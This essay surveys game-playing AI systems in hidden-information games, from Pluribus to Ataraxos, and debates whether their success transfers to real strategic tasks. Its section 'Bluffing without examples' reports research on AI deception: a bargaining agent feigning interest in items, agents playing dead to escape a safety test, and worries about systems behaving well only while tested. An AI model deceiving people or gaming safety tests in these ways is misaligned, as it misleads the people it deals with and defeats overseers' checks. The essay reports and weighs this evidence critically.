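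These results are statistically weaker than the one for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus wins. With a two-tailed test, the first result would fall just short of significance at the 5% level, with a p-value of about 0.055. Together, the two matches are more convincing, with a combined p-value of about 0.004 if they are independent.

The blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and Brown and Sandholm put the cost at about $144. Libratus's blueprint had taken almost 500 times as much computing, though its game had fewer players.

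### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Two other systems from 2019 played real-time video games in which a match involves thousands of decisions and players see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player builds an army and tries to destroy the other's base. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a contest between two teams of five. Both systems used a neural network to turn observations directly into actions, without searching during play.

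AlphaStar first learned from human games and then played in a league that included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the others. OpenAI Five learned without human games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that OpenAI Five played against its current and earlier versions and received hand-designed rewards for progress during a match as well as for winning.

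Smithsonian Magazine reported that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank and could beat 99.8% of online players. Some humans were still ahead of it. OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none in April 2019.

Critics objected that the contests were uneven. An early version of AlphaStar could take in everything visible on the map at once and act in bursts too fast and precise for a human. The version that reached Grandmaster had to move a camera around the map, and DeepMind limited how fast it could act. OpenAI Five read the state of the game directly as data, and its matches allowed only 17 of more than 100 playable characters. Some of the programs' success may therefore have come from speed, precision or a simplified game. Brown and Sandholm note that humans learned to beat both programs with experience, possibly because neither training method guarantees an equilibrium.

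### Stratego without search

Stratego is a turn-based board game for two players. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights another piece, so players can bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong. Each player has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and a game often lasts hundreds of moves. Poker programs consider every hand an opponent might hold, but a Stratego program can't consider every arrangement an opponent might have chosen.

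Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues describe DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, which did not use search, in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained it with Regularized Nash Dynamics, a method that addresses the tendency of strategies to oscillate in self-play. CFR handles this by averaging strategies, which is awkward to do with a large neural network.

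Regularized Nash Dynamics instead charges each player a penalty for departing from a reference strategy. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, write the aim at each decision as maximizing

average value − η × D(strategy, reference),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The best strategy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(value/η) and rescales the results to add up to one.

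If the reference gives two moves equal probability and one is worth 0.1 more, the program picks the better move 55% of the time with η at 0.5, 73% of the time with η at 0.1, and almost always with η at 0.01. A strong penalty stops small differences in value from causing large swings in play, but it also keeps the program close to a reference that may be poor. Training can reduce this problem by gradually moving the reference towards the strategy just learned, or by weakening the penalty. Such methods provably converge to an equilibrium under certain conditions, but in games as large as Stratego the evidence that they work is mainly empirical.

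DeepNash won 97% of its games against other programs, according to The Decoder. In April 2022 it also won 42 of 50 games against people on the website Gravon and entered the site's all-time top three. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and co-author of the DeepNash paper, expected the program to do very well at a World Championship.

In 2023, visitors to the Stratego World Championship played DeepNash in a demonstration. It won 19 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Researchers who built a later program argue that the Gravon result overstated DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left the site by then, and its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses. They are rivals, but the 2023 results support their argument. DeepNash played at expert level but was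 not superhuman.

### Fog of War chess and the trouble with common knowledge

Unlike DeepNash, which relied on learning alone, Obscuro relies almost entirely on search. It plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Players get no warning of check and win by capturing the opponent's king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) introduced the program and appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

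Search algorithms for poker start from common knowledge, meaning what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. In heads-up hold'em, the public cards and the bets are common knowledge, and only the private cards are hidden. That leaves at most about 1.6 million combinations of the two players' hands, few enough for a computer to hold in memory.

Fog of War chess can't be divided so neatly. If a position White considers possible were the real one, Black would have to consider other positions, including some that White has already ruled out. In some of those, White would have to consider still others. Zhang and Sandholm give two seemingly unrelated positions that are linked by nine levels of this "I think that you think" reasoning. A traditional search would have to include every position in the chain. There can be as many as 10^18 of them, although usually no more than a million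 fit one player's own observations.

Obscuro limits its reasoning about what each player knows about the other's knowledge. It drops a position if it can deduce that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. It keeps positions that it has ruled out but that the opponent may still think possible, which lets it bluff. Some earlier programs for hidden-information chess assumed that the opponent could see everything, which makes bluffing pointless. Obscuro's shortcut isn't always sound, because a dropped position can in theory affect the best move, but Zhang and Sandholm find that it often works in practice.

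On each turn, Obscuro picks a few hundred positions at random from those that fit the information it has. It adds them to what is left of its previous calculation and solves the resulting small game with a fast version of CFR. Then it extends the most relevant lines of play and solves the game again, repeating both steps until its time runs out. To rate the positions where its calculation stops, it uses the evaluation function of Stockfish, an ordinary chess program, which assumes that both sides can see the whole board.

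Zhang and Sandholm also found that Obscuro plays better with less randomness. It chooses randomly among at most three moves, and only when it evaluates this as safe. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability. The restricted version scored 70% against an unrestricted one.

Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varying strength, then beat the top-ranked Fog of War chess player on chess.com 16 games to 4. It ran on ordinary consumer hardware. The match lasted only two days, and each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. This is the normal pace for Fog of War chess, but it gives humans little time to reason about what the opponent knows. The result shows that Obscuro is better at the game as people play it, but it is weaker evidence of how a strong human would do with an hour to think.

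### Stratego with search

Obscuro keeps a full list of the possible positions. No computer could do that in Stratego, so the next program, Ataraxos, learned to guess the hidden pieces instead. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and two other universities introduced it in November 2025 in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that *Nature* published a revised paper, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, on 30 September 2026.

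Ataraxos has one network that arranges its pieces and another that moves them. Both start from random play and learn by self-play. As in DeepNash's training, a penalty keeps the strategy near a reference strategy. For moves, the reference picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves. Training also limits how far each update can change the strategy. Sokota and colleagues reduce both the penalty and the size of the updates as training goes on. When the penalty fell too fast, the program improved quickly at first but became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. When it fell too slowly, the program did not reach its full strength.

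Sokota and colleagues then train a third network to predict the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces, using examples from self-play games, where those ranks are recorded.

During a match, Ataraxos chooses each move in three steps:

1. The third network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, with likelier ones coming up more often.
2. For each move it is considering, Ataraxos plays the game forward from these arrangements, using its own move network for both sides, and averages the network's ratings of the positions it reaches.
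3. It adjusts the move network's probabilities in favour of moves that did well, and draws its move from the result.

The third step uses the same kind of formula as training. It penalizes departures from the move network and, less heavily, departures from the reference. With the settings from the main match, if the network and the reference give two moves equal probability, a lead of 0.02 in average rating makes the higher-rated move about 2.5 times as likely as the other.

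The penalty for departing from the network was essential. Search with the penalty raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095, the network's rating without search, to 2,218 on the Elo scale used in chess, but search without the penalty lowered it to 1,733. The simulated games assume an opponent who plays like Ataraxos, so an unrestrained search learns to beat the quirks of that one opponent. Libratus's designers had faced a similar danger in unsafe search. Kubicek and colleagues point out that Ataraxos's method adjusts the strategy only once per decision, which limits both how much more exploitable it can become and how much it can improve.

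### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. He played 20 games over three weeks and received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found.

Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If it had been no better than Niemeijer and the games were independent, there would have been a probability of about 0.00026 that it won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games were not independent, because Niemeijer changed his approach during the match, but these changes should, if anything, have helped him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 World Championship. Both results are much stronger evidence of superhuman play than DeepNash's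 record. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer works.

Players noticed that Ataraxos's pieces were hard to identify from the way they moved. Ataraxos avoided some common human bluffs and made others that humans consider too risky. When it was behind, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some players find rude.

Ataraxos's training runs would have cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, based partly on one DeepNash developer's memory of how long the training took. The estimate is rough, but even a large error would leave a gap of several hundredfold. Faster software and cheaper hardware explain only part of the gap, since Ataraxos also needed about one thirtieth as many practice games as DeepNash.

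The same team applied its methods to three other games. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, its program won four 50-game series against three of the world's top four players. One of them, Niemeijer, played two series, the first against a version of the program without search and the second against a version with it. He lost the second more heavily, although both versions placed their pieces in the same way and he had already had 50 games to study the first version.

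The other two games involve cooperation, and in both the team compared its programs only with other programs. In the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, where two players ally against a third, the team's program beat the best earlier ones. The team also set records in Hanabi, a card game in which all players work together and each can see everyone's cards but their own. All the Hanabi players were copies of the same system, so the results show that it can coordinate with itself, but not how well it would work with an unfamiliar partner.

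### Two results from 2026

Generals.io is also a real-time game, but on a much smaller scale than StarCraft II. Two players spread armies across a grid, see only the squares next to their territory, and try to capture each other's base. Straka and colleagues trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. They left out most of what had made AlphaStar and OpenAI Five complicated, using no human games, rewards for partial progress or league of past opponents. The program also does not search during play.

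Training began with easier games, with the bases two to six squares apart, because an untrained player moving at random almost never finds a distant base. Later games placed the bases further apart.

The program led the public rankings in all ten weeks of a two-month trial. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Each player can make only one move every half second, so the program could not win by acting faster, although it may still have been quicker to decide. Part of its network appears to track where the hidden base is. After the armies had met but before the program had seen the base, this part focused on the correct three-by-three block of squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

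Competitive Pokémon has been harder. In its official doubles format, both players choose their moves at the same time from about a hundred options each, and one pair of choices can have hundreds of random outcomes. Poker-style search has to deal with all of these. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) reports a program that won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches against online players with an average rating of about 1,320. Its own rating peaked at 1,492, which is good enough for the top 500 but well short of superhuman.

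### Falling costs and wider use

The table lists the main results, with Libratus for comparison. The costs cover different things and are only a rough guide.

| Game | System | Year | Human opposition | Result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-up no-limit hold'em | Libratus | 2017 | Four leading specialists | Won 147 mbb/hand | About 25 million core hours, including experiments |
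| Six-player no-limit hold'em | Pluribus | 2019 | 15 professionals in two formats | Won 48 and 32 mbb/hand | About $144 for the blueprint |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | 2019 | Online players | Above 99.8% of players | 44 days of training on specialized chips |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | 2019 | OG, world champions | Won 2–0 under restricted rules | Ten months of training |
| Stratego | DeepNash | 2022 | Online players, few of them elite | Won 42 of 50 | Roughly $3–4.5 million |
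| Fog of War chess | Obscuro | 2025 | Top-ranked online player | Won 16–4 | Consumer hardware; borrowed Stockfish's evaluation |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | 2025 | Pim Niemeijer | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | Under $8,000 |
| Generals.io | Program by Straka and colleagues | 2026 | Two strongest players | Won 189–67 and 32–18 | Seven days on four graphics processors |

Costs have not fallen steadily. Pluribus's blueprint cost far less in 2019 than Ataraxos's training did in 2025, partly because six-player poker still has few enough private hands for poker methods to work. The clearest comparison is within Stratego, where Ataraxos achieved a better result than a far more expensive program from three years earlier. Even so, its $8,000 figure excludes salaries and failed experiments. For Libratus, experiments and evaluation accounted for about half of the computing.

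The methods have also become more general. CFR with poker-style search worked where players could list each other's possible hands, while Ataraxos's approach works in board and card games, whether players compete or cooperate. General-purpose learning algorithms now match or beat many specialized ones. But programs still have to train separately for each game, and Ataraxos's Stratego networks cannot play Hanabi.

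### What the games have in common

All these games have fixed rules that every player knows and that define every legal move. Nobody can change the stakes or add a player partway through. Each game also ends in a clear score, so a program can measure whether a change to its strategy helped. Players communicate only through their moves, unlike in the board game Diplomacy, where the program Cicero negotiates with people in writing.

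Above all, a computer can simulate each game exactly and very fast. Ataraxos played 163 million games of Stratego in training, which would take a person more than 18,000 years at one game an hour without a break. The simulator for Generals.io can run more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor, and it reproduced 10,000 real games without error. Building an accurate simulator takes care even when a game's rules are published. Yu's first test of a Pokémon simulator found mismatches in 6 of 500 turns, which revealed four bugs. Sokota and colleagues expect practical uses in strategic problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators.

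## The view that game results foreshadow strategic AI elsewhere

Since Libratus, the builders of these programs have said that their techniques would be useful well beyond games. According to this transfer view, superhuman results in hidden-information games foreshadow AI that is strong at real strategic tasks. Some people who hold the view welcome that prospect, while others worry about it.

### The builders' argument

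In the Libratus paper, Brown and Sandholm argue roughly as follows:

1. Hidden information is everywhere in real strategic interactions. Their examples are business strategy, negotiation, strategic pricing, finance, cybersecurity and military applications.
2. Libratus's techniques use no expert knowledge of poker and no human data.
3. The same techniques should therefore work on other strategic problems with hidden information, as long as someone can model the problem as a game.

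They call the techniques "largely domain independent" and expect the approach to be important for the spread of AI.

Negotiation and security clearly involve hidden information. A buyer doesn't know the lowest price a seller would accept, and a company defending its network doesn't know which machines an intruder has already entered. The claim that game-playing programs learned without human data is nearly right. Libratus computed its own strategy for how to play after each bet, and Ataraxos later reached the top level of Stratego after starting from random play. But Brown and Sandholm chose most of Libratus's bet sizes by looking at what earlier top programs had used, and its self-improver based its suggestions on its human opponents' bets.

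The conclusion is less secure, because other things matter besides hidden information. Libratus's guarantees cover two-player zero-sum games, while in business and negotiation both sides can often gain. Pluribus partly closed this gap by winning at six-player poker, where no guarantee applies. Sandholm said in the U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* (2019) that beating five opponents at once opened the way to "a wide variety of real-world problems". But six-player poker is still zero-sum, so the result doesn't show that the methods can find a deal that benefits everyone.

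Brown made a similar case to Quartz in 2019. He called the techniques very general and said that work on hidden information was fundamental to getting AI into the real world. Purush Iyer of the Army Research Office considered the work extremely relevant to cybersecurity and defence. These opinions are informed but not disinterested, since Iyer's office helped fund the research and Sandholm had founded companies to sell military and business applications.

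DeepMind was more careful in its claims for DeepNash. In *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) wrote that their training method applies directly to other two-player zero-sum games. Beyond such games, they said only that it had the potential to address large real-world problems, and that they hoped it would help with tasks such as managing traffic, where many drivers have different goals and don't know each other's intentions.

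### The need for a model

One objection is that most real tasks lack the complete set of rules that poker has. Before CFR or any similar method can start, someone has to specify what each side can do, what each side knows and what every outcome is worth.

The researchers who built the poker programs accept this view, but they distinguish between a program and the ideas behind it. Sandholm told Quartz that the code written for Pluribus was useless for anything except poker, but that the underlying concepts could be used to automate business negotiations or direct cybersecurity. Brown said of the program, "At the end of the day, this is a poker bot." Neil Burch, who worked on Cepheus, made the same distinction in 2015. In an interview quoted in Card Player's *Poker Bot Technology Being Applied By US Military*, he said that most of the previous decade's poker research had been on general techniques.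 Researchers tested them on games because games have well-described rules and are easy to score. On this account, the existing science can be applied to a new problem once someone has built a model of it.

The reply works best where a model already exists, as in the simulated war games that armies use to rehearse plans. Card Player, citing *Wired*, reports Sandholm's complaint that these simulations give the enemy only a few strategies, so a plan that does well in training may be easy for a real enemy to exploit. An equilibrium calculation would test the plan against every strategy the model allows. Later programs also require less from the modeller. Obscuro doesn't need the players' common knowledge to be small, and Ataraxos doesn't need a list of everything the opponent might be hiding.

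Where no model exists, the reply leaves most of the work undone, and even a good algorithm can perform badly if its model is poor. Claudico folded strong hands because its simplified model of poker misrepresented how many chips it had already bet. Its developers could find that error because they knew the real rules, but someone modeling a merger negotiation has no such rules to check the model against.

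### Bluffing without examples

The same results can be read as a warning. Quartz described Pluribus as succeeding at a kind of deceit people once thought only humans could master. The programs also learned to bluff without anyone showing them how, and in Kuhn poker CFR bluffs by its second round of practice.

Bluffs in larger games can look much more cunning. In one Stratego game described by Perolat and colleagues, DeepNash used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an opponent's Colonel. The human concluded that the pursuer was probably the Marshal, the highest-ranking piece, and tried to lure it toward the Spy, which can capture a Marshal. DeepNash captured the Spy while risking only the Scout.

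In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argue from cases like these that deception is especially likely to emerge when developers train a system to win a game with a social element. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, so an AI system can deceive without having beliefs or intentions of its own. Their examples include a large bet by Pluribus that scared players with better hands into folding, and AlphaStar's feints, in which it sent forces to a place it was not going to attack.

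Park and colleagues also describe a program that Meta trained to bargain with people over a set of items. It learned to feign interest in items it did not value so that it could later give them up and appear to compromise, a tactic Meta's researchers had not designed. In another case, AI agents learned to play dead during a safety test meant to remove the fastest-replicating variants. Park and colleagues fear that more capable systems will behave well during testing in order to be released, and that people will use deceptive systems for fraud and election tampering.

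The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects an AI much smarter than people to be good at manipulation "because it would have learned that from us". Self-play adds to this worry, because if a program can discover bluffing by playing against itself, removing examples of human deceit from its training data would not be enough to prevent deception.

Poker bluffs, however, are weak evidence of deception as Park and colleagues define it. A balanced bettor profits from bluffing even when the caller knows exactly what fraction of the bets are bluffs. Bluffing works because the caller can't see the cards, and it doesn't require a false belief about how often the bettor bluffs. AlphaStar's feints are open to a different doubt, because AlphaStar first learned from human games and may have copied the feints from them.

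The bargaining program is much better evidence. Conceding an item helped it only if the other person wrongly believed it had wanted that item. Training for honesty may not solve the problem, since Cicero broke promises to other Diplomacy players even though Meta had tried to make it honest. These cases support the claim that systems trained to win will tend to mislead people when deception gives them an advantage. They are weaker evidence of how often it would do so outside games, where people can check claims, remember who lied to them and refuse to deal with that party again.

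### A short step past the professionals

The pace of progress is another reason for concern. Claudico lost in 2015 and Libratus won in January 2017, a swing of about 24 bb/100, which is nearly five times a strong professional's win rate. Anyone who judged the danger by the 2015 result would have had little time to prepare.

The size of the swing from Claudico to Libratus is uncertain, because the Claudico result was barely statistically significant and Libratus also used far more computing power. Programs had taken nine years to go from narrowly beating professionals at the fixed-bet game to beating them at no-limit. The poker results suggest that a program can go from clearly worse than the best humans to clearly better in a couple of years, after a much longer period of slow progress.

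### What experts had forecast

On average, AI researchers were not surprised. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 about 32 possible milestones, with each person answering only some of the questions. The 37 who answered about AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker gave a median forecast of 3.6 years, or about the beginning of 2020.

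Pluribus arrived in July 2019, and Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* called six-player hold'em the last major milestone in the game. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that three judges all agreed that Pluribus had met the survey's poker milestone. Their ruling is reasonable, although Pluribus played separate hands rather than a tournament, where players' stacks carry over from one hand to the next. The same survey's median forecast for beating the best humans at StarCraft II was six years, and Alexander still lists that milestone as unmet.

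The next survey makes the accurate poker forecast look less impressive. Grace repeated the questions in 2022 with mostly different researchers, and their median forecast for the poker milestone was 2027, eight years after Pluribus had met it. Alexander points out that the 2022 panel did just as badly on milestones that ChatGPT met about three months later. Respondents may have assumed that the survey asked only about things that hadn't happened yet, but that wouldn't explain those errors. He suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds sensible for the difficulty of the task, whatever the date, in which case the 2016 panel was partly lucky.

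None of the 32 milestones in these surveys involved negotiation or cybersecurity, so the surveys can't show whether poker results foreshadow strategic AI elsewhere. The 2022 answers give some support to the worried version of this view, because many AI researchers apparently failed to notice a well-publicized success in their own field.

### What happened to online poker

Park and colleagues want laws that would require AI systems to identify themselves as AI. Online poker sites have for years had a stricter rule that bans programs from playing at all. Online poker is also the one market where strategic software doesn't have to apply its skills to a different task, since the programs play the same game for real money.

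Bots were profitable in online poker long before they were superhuman. By 2012, according to Stop Predatory Gambling's *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (2012), they were good enough to win tens of thousands of dollars on major sites, and PokerStars was closing their accounts and confiscating their winnings. A bot can make money by beating the people at its table, even if it can't beat the world's best players, and it can play all day.

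Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya (2024), in *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker*, investigated the best-known poker bot operation, Bot Farm Corporation, which a group of mathematically talented students started in Siberia. Chellel says in Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024) that the group's program beat programs from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta at a computer poker competition in 2012 and 2013. The group sold partners access for a share of their winnings. This earned the group $10 million a year at one point, according to leaked documents described in Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*.

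The business needed more than good strategy. When sites began using software to detect bots, the group hired programmers to imitate human mouse movements, chat messages and pauses for thought. The partners rented offices, employed staff and found hundreds of real people to open accounts and show identification. The program also adjusted to each opponent's past play, which Libratus was designed not to do. Libratus had to withstand four experts looking for its weaknesses, whereas a commercial bot earns more by exploiting weak players.

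In the interview *Poker bots have invaded online gambling* (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024), Chellel said that today's bots play better than any professional ever has. That is plausible, given how little Pluribus cost to train, but nobody has published a match that shows it for the bots on commercial sites. The group's early competition wins don't show it either, since the leading university program still lost to professionals at no-limit in 2015.

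Other players cheat with real-time assistance: they consult a solver or a database of solved situations during a hand and click the buttons themselves. In September 2020 the site GGPoker banned 40 accounts for this and confiscated $1,175,305 from 13 of them (*GGPoker bans 40 accounts for using Real Time Assistance*, 2020). On another occasion, according to Card Player, GGPoker consulted the solver company GTO Wizard and then blocked 31 accounts.

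Strong play can expose a cheat. *What Does PartyPoker Do To Catch and Stop Cheaters?* explains that the site's investigators start with accounts that play a very large number of hands, play close to the equilibrium strategy, or resemble each other statistically. A careful cheat therefore has to make some mistakes on purpose, which reduces the advantage of cheating.

The documented losses are modest. Partypoker closed 277 bot accounts and returned $735,000 to players, according to Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019). According to Vixio's *Latest Gambling News*, 888poker refunded $362,893 to 4,068 customers in 2023, or about $89 each, and more than $1.2 million from 2021 to 2023. These refunds and GGPoker's confiscations in 2020 total about $3.1 million over several years. Chellel estimates that poker sites take in around $3 billion a year.

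These figures cover only the cheats whom the sites caught and chose to report. Bot Farm Corporation's income in a single good year was about three times the total, so the real losses are probably much larger, but nobody has a reliable estimate. Sites also have some incentive to tolerate bots, which pay fees like other players. Chellel found that some private online poker clubs invited bots to keep tables busy when few people were playing.

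Bots may do more damage by driving people away from poker. Morgan Stanley analysts called them an existential problem for the game, Bloomberg reports. Chris Moneymaker, whose 2003 World Series win helped start the online poker boom, told Bloomberg that the game might not exist in a few years unless the industry dealt with bots.

Two years later the sites are still open and still fighting bots. In October 2026 the site QQPK banned 724 accounts for automated play after players on a forum had flagged 2,587, according to Patrickson in *AI Poker Bots*, an article on a website that earns commission from poker rooms. The same month, GGPoker announced a ban on all third-party poker software, which took effect on 1 December according to Miller (2026) in *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives*. PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026) links the ban to a "superuser"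 scandal, in which cheats could see their opponents' cards. That kind of cheating takes no strategic skill, so the ban was not mainly a response to better AI.

The history of online poker supports one part of the worried version of this view. People used strong strategic software for profit as soon as they could, despite a ban, and the sites have not managed to keep it out. But this history is no evidence that the same software could do anything except play poker.

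### What the view predicts

The transfer view is useful only if evidence could count against it. It leads to several predictions:

- Superhuman players should be hard to exploit, even for an opponent who looks for unusual strategies. A company could hardly trust its security to a program that collapses when an attacker does something strange.
- If poker draws on a general strategic skill, language models that play it well should also tend to do well at other tasks that call for strategy. The builders did not claim this, since their argument is about techniques, but people often read it into a win at poker.
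- Programs built with self-play and search should match human experts at negotiation once someone has modelled the task, and without learning from human negotiators. According to the worried version, they should also discover misleading tactics that nobody taught them.
- The same methods should produce strong attackers or defenders in cybersecurity and military planning, and organizations should be using them.

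The view has no deadline, which makes it easier to defend than it should be. But Libratus won almost ten years ago, and its builders considered the techniques general even then. If the best systems for negotiation and security now rely on other methods, the builders can no longer answer that it is too early to tell.

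## The view that game results show little outside the game

According to the no-transfer view, a program's win at poker shows that it can play poker but is little evidence of how it would do at any other task. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued for this view in detail in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a few months after Pluribus beat professional poker players. He accepts that programs play some games better than any human, but denies that this brings them closer to handling tasks they were not built for.

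### Skill that practice can buy

It is fair to assume that a person who plays chess at a high level is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a champion must have learned it with abilities that also work on other problems. Chollet argues that the same inference fails for programs, because developers can make a program skilled at a known task without giving it any such abilities, either by building in knowledge of the task or by letting the program practise without limit.

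Chollet's extreme case is a program that finds the most similar situation in a vast table and takes the good action listed there. With enough entries it could master any video game, since the game can generate as much data as the developers want, but it would be useless at a second game. Cepheus is close to being such a program. It plays fixed-bet poker almost perfectly by using stored probabilities for every decision point, and those probabilities can't be used in any other game.

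Libratus and Ataraxos search during play and can respond well to positions they did not encounter in training. Chollet calls this local generalization, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar task. Broad generalization includes handling situations the designers did not foresee, and a negotiator probably needs it when the other side proposes a merger instead of a sale.

Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. By that measure, Ataraxos looks less impressive than its record against Pim Niemeijer suggests, because it needed 163 million practice games. Long practice doesn't guarantee robust play either. Chollet notes that OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2, yet non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

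The builders of Libratus could accept most of this, since they claimed that their techniques were general, not that their program was intelligent. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) addresses that claim more directly. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, points out that DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of go, a representation of the board, a procedure for exploring moves and replies, and a way of exploiting the board's symmetry, although its developers said it had mastered the game without human knowledge. For chess, they removed the symmetry because rotating a chess position produces a different one. Marcus adds that DeepStack needed another set of built-in structures for poker, so on this account much of the generality comes from programmers adapting the programs to each game.

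Marcus concluded that DeepMind's methods might be enough for two-player zero-sum games without chance or hidden information, but would probably work less well on other problems. Researchers have since succeeded well beyond such games, but they still had to write each new game's rules into a simulator and train a new system for it.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the mistake of treating every AI success as progress along a single path to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

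Mitchell also warns against describing programs in words from human psychology, and "bluff" is a good example. A person who bluffs usually has some idea of what the opponent will believe. CFR bluffs in Kuhn poker because its running total of regret for betting has risen above zero. The word makes it easy to credit the program with a general ability to deceive, when it has only a set of betting frequencies for one game.

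Some people who build game programs have similar doubts. Aske Plaat's *Learning to Play*, a textbook with a 2020 preface, presents skill at two-person strategy games as one kind of intelligence. Plaat writes that knowing the future of the human race surely requires more than understanding game-playing programs.

### What poker supplies and other tasks do not

The no-transfer view is more convincing when it focuses on the specific conditions poker programs depend on rather than on intelligence in general. A poker program has complete rules, known payoffs, a fixed set of actions, an exact simulator, almost unlimited practice, and an opponent whose interests are directly opposed to its own. A negotiator or a network defender usually lacks most of these.

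Suppose a company models its network as a game and computes an equilibrium strategy for defending it, but the model omits an old laptop that still has access. An intruder who finds the laptop can still get in, even if the strategy has zero exploitability within the model, because the equilibrium guarantee covers only the moves the model includes.

Wrong payoffs lead to bad strategies even when the rules are right. In Brown and Sandholm's coin game, a guesser who mixes up the two sale prices loses 50 cents per coin on average instead of breaking even. A house buyer who misjudges what the seller could get from someone else makes the same kind of mistake.

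Poker players can surprise a program only by betting an unusual amount. When this happened, Libratus added the exact bet to its calculation and solved again, which worked because the rules determine what any bet does. In a negotiation, a supplier asked for a lower price may instead offer a longer warranty or suggest bringing in a third company. No rule determines how such a proposal affects the rest of the talks, so a program that had not considered it would have no defined game to solve.

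Small errors in a simulator add up. At the error rate Yu first found in the Pokémon simulator, about 45% of simulated 50-turn sequences would contain at least one mistake if the errors were independent. Training can make matters worse, because self-play rewards whatever wins in the simulator, including tactics that work only because of its errors. For example, a sales program that practised on simulated customers who always give in after the third refusal would learn to refuse three times, and it would lose real customers.

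Being able to play many games without real losses helps with measuring skill as well as learning it. A firm that negotiated 100 contracts a year, with results as noisy as poker's, would need 2,600 years to confirm that it had an edge as large as a good poker professional's. It could not use AIVAT to correct for luck, because nobody knows the exact probabilities of events in a negotiation. Real trials can also do damage, so a company can't let thousands of intruders into its network to find out which defences work.

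The equilibrium guarantee depends on the last condition. Suppose early delivery is worth $10,000 to a buyer and costs the seller $2,000. If the buyer pays $5,000 extra for it, the buyer gains $5,000 and the seller gains $3,000. A program built for zero-sum play cannot represent this bargain, because it counts every dollar the seller gains as a dollar the buyer loses. Bargaining can also have many equilibria, so even a correct model may not identify a single way to play.

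A task that meets these conditions should suit the same methods even if nobody thinks of it as a game. Chollet wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. In 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices, a problem with exact rules, an exact score and attempts limited only by computing power. The claim that game methods work only in games is therefore false, but this success came on a task that meets the conditions.

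### What followed earlier milestones

Earlier victories in games also raised hopes. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a neural network from IBM, taught itself backgammon by self-play and came close to the best human players, but such networks took about twenty more years to master other games. Plaat recalls that game researchers widely thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and that students' failed attempts seemed to confirm this, until a network learned to play Atari video games in 2013. Combining neural networks with self-play then proved extremely powerful. TD-Gammon used the right idea, but its success gave no indication of how long the idea would take to work elsewhere.

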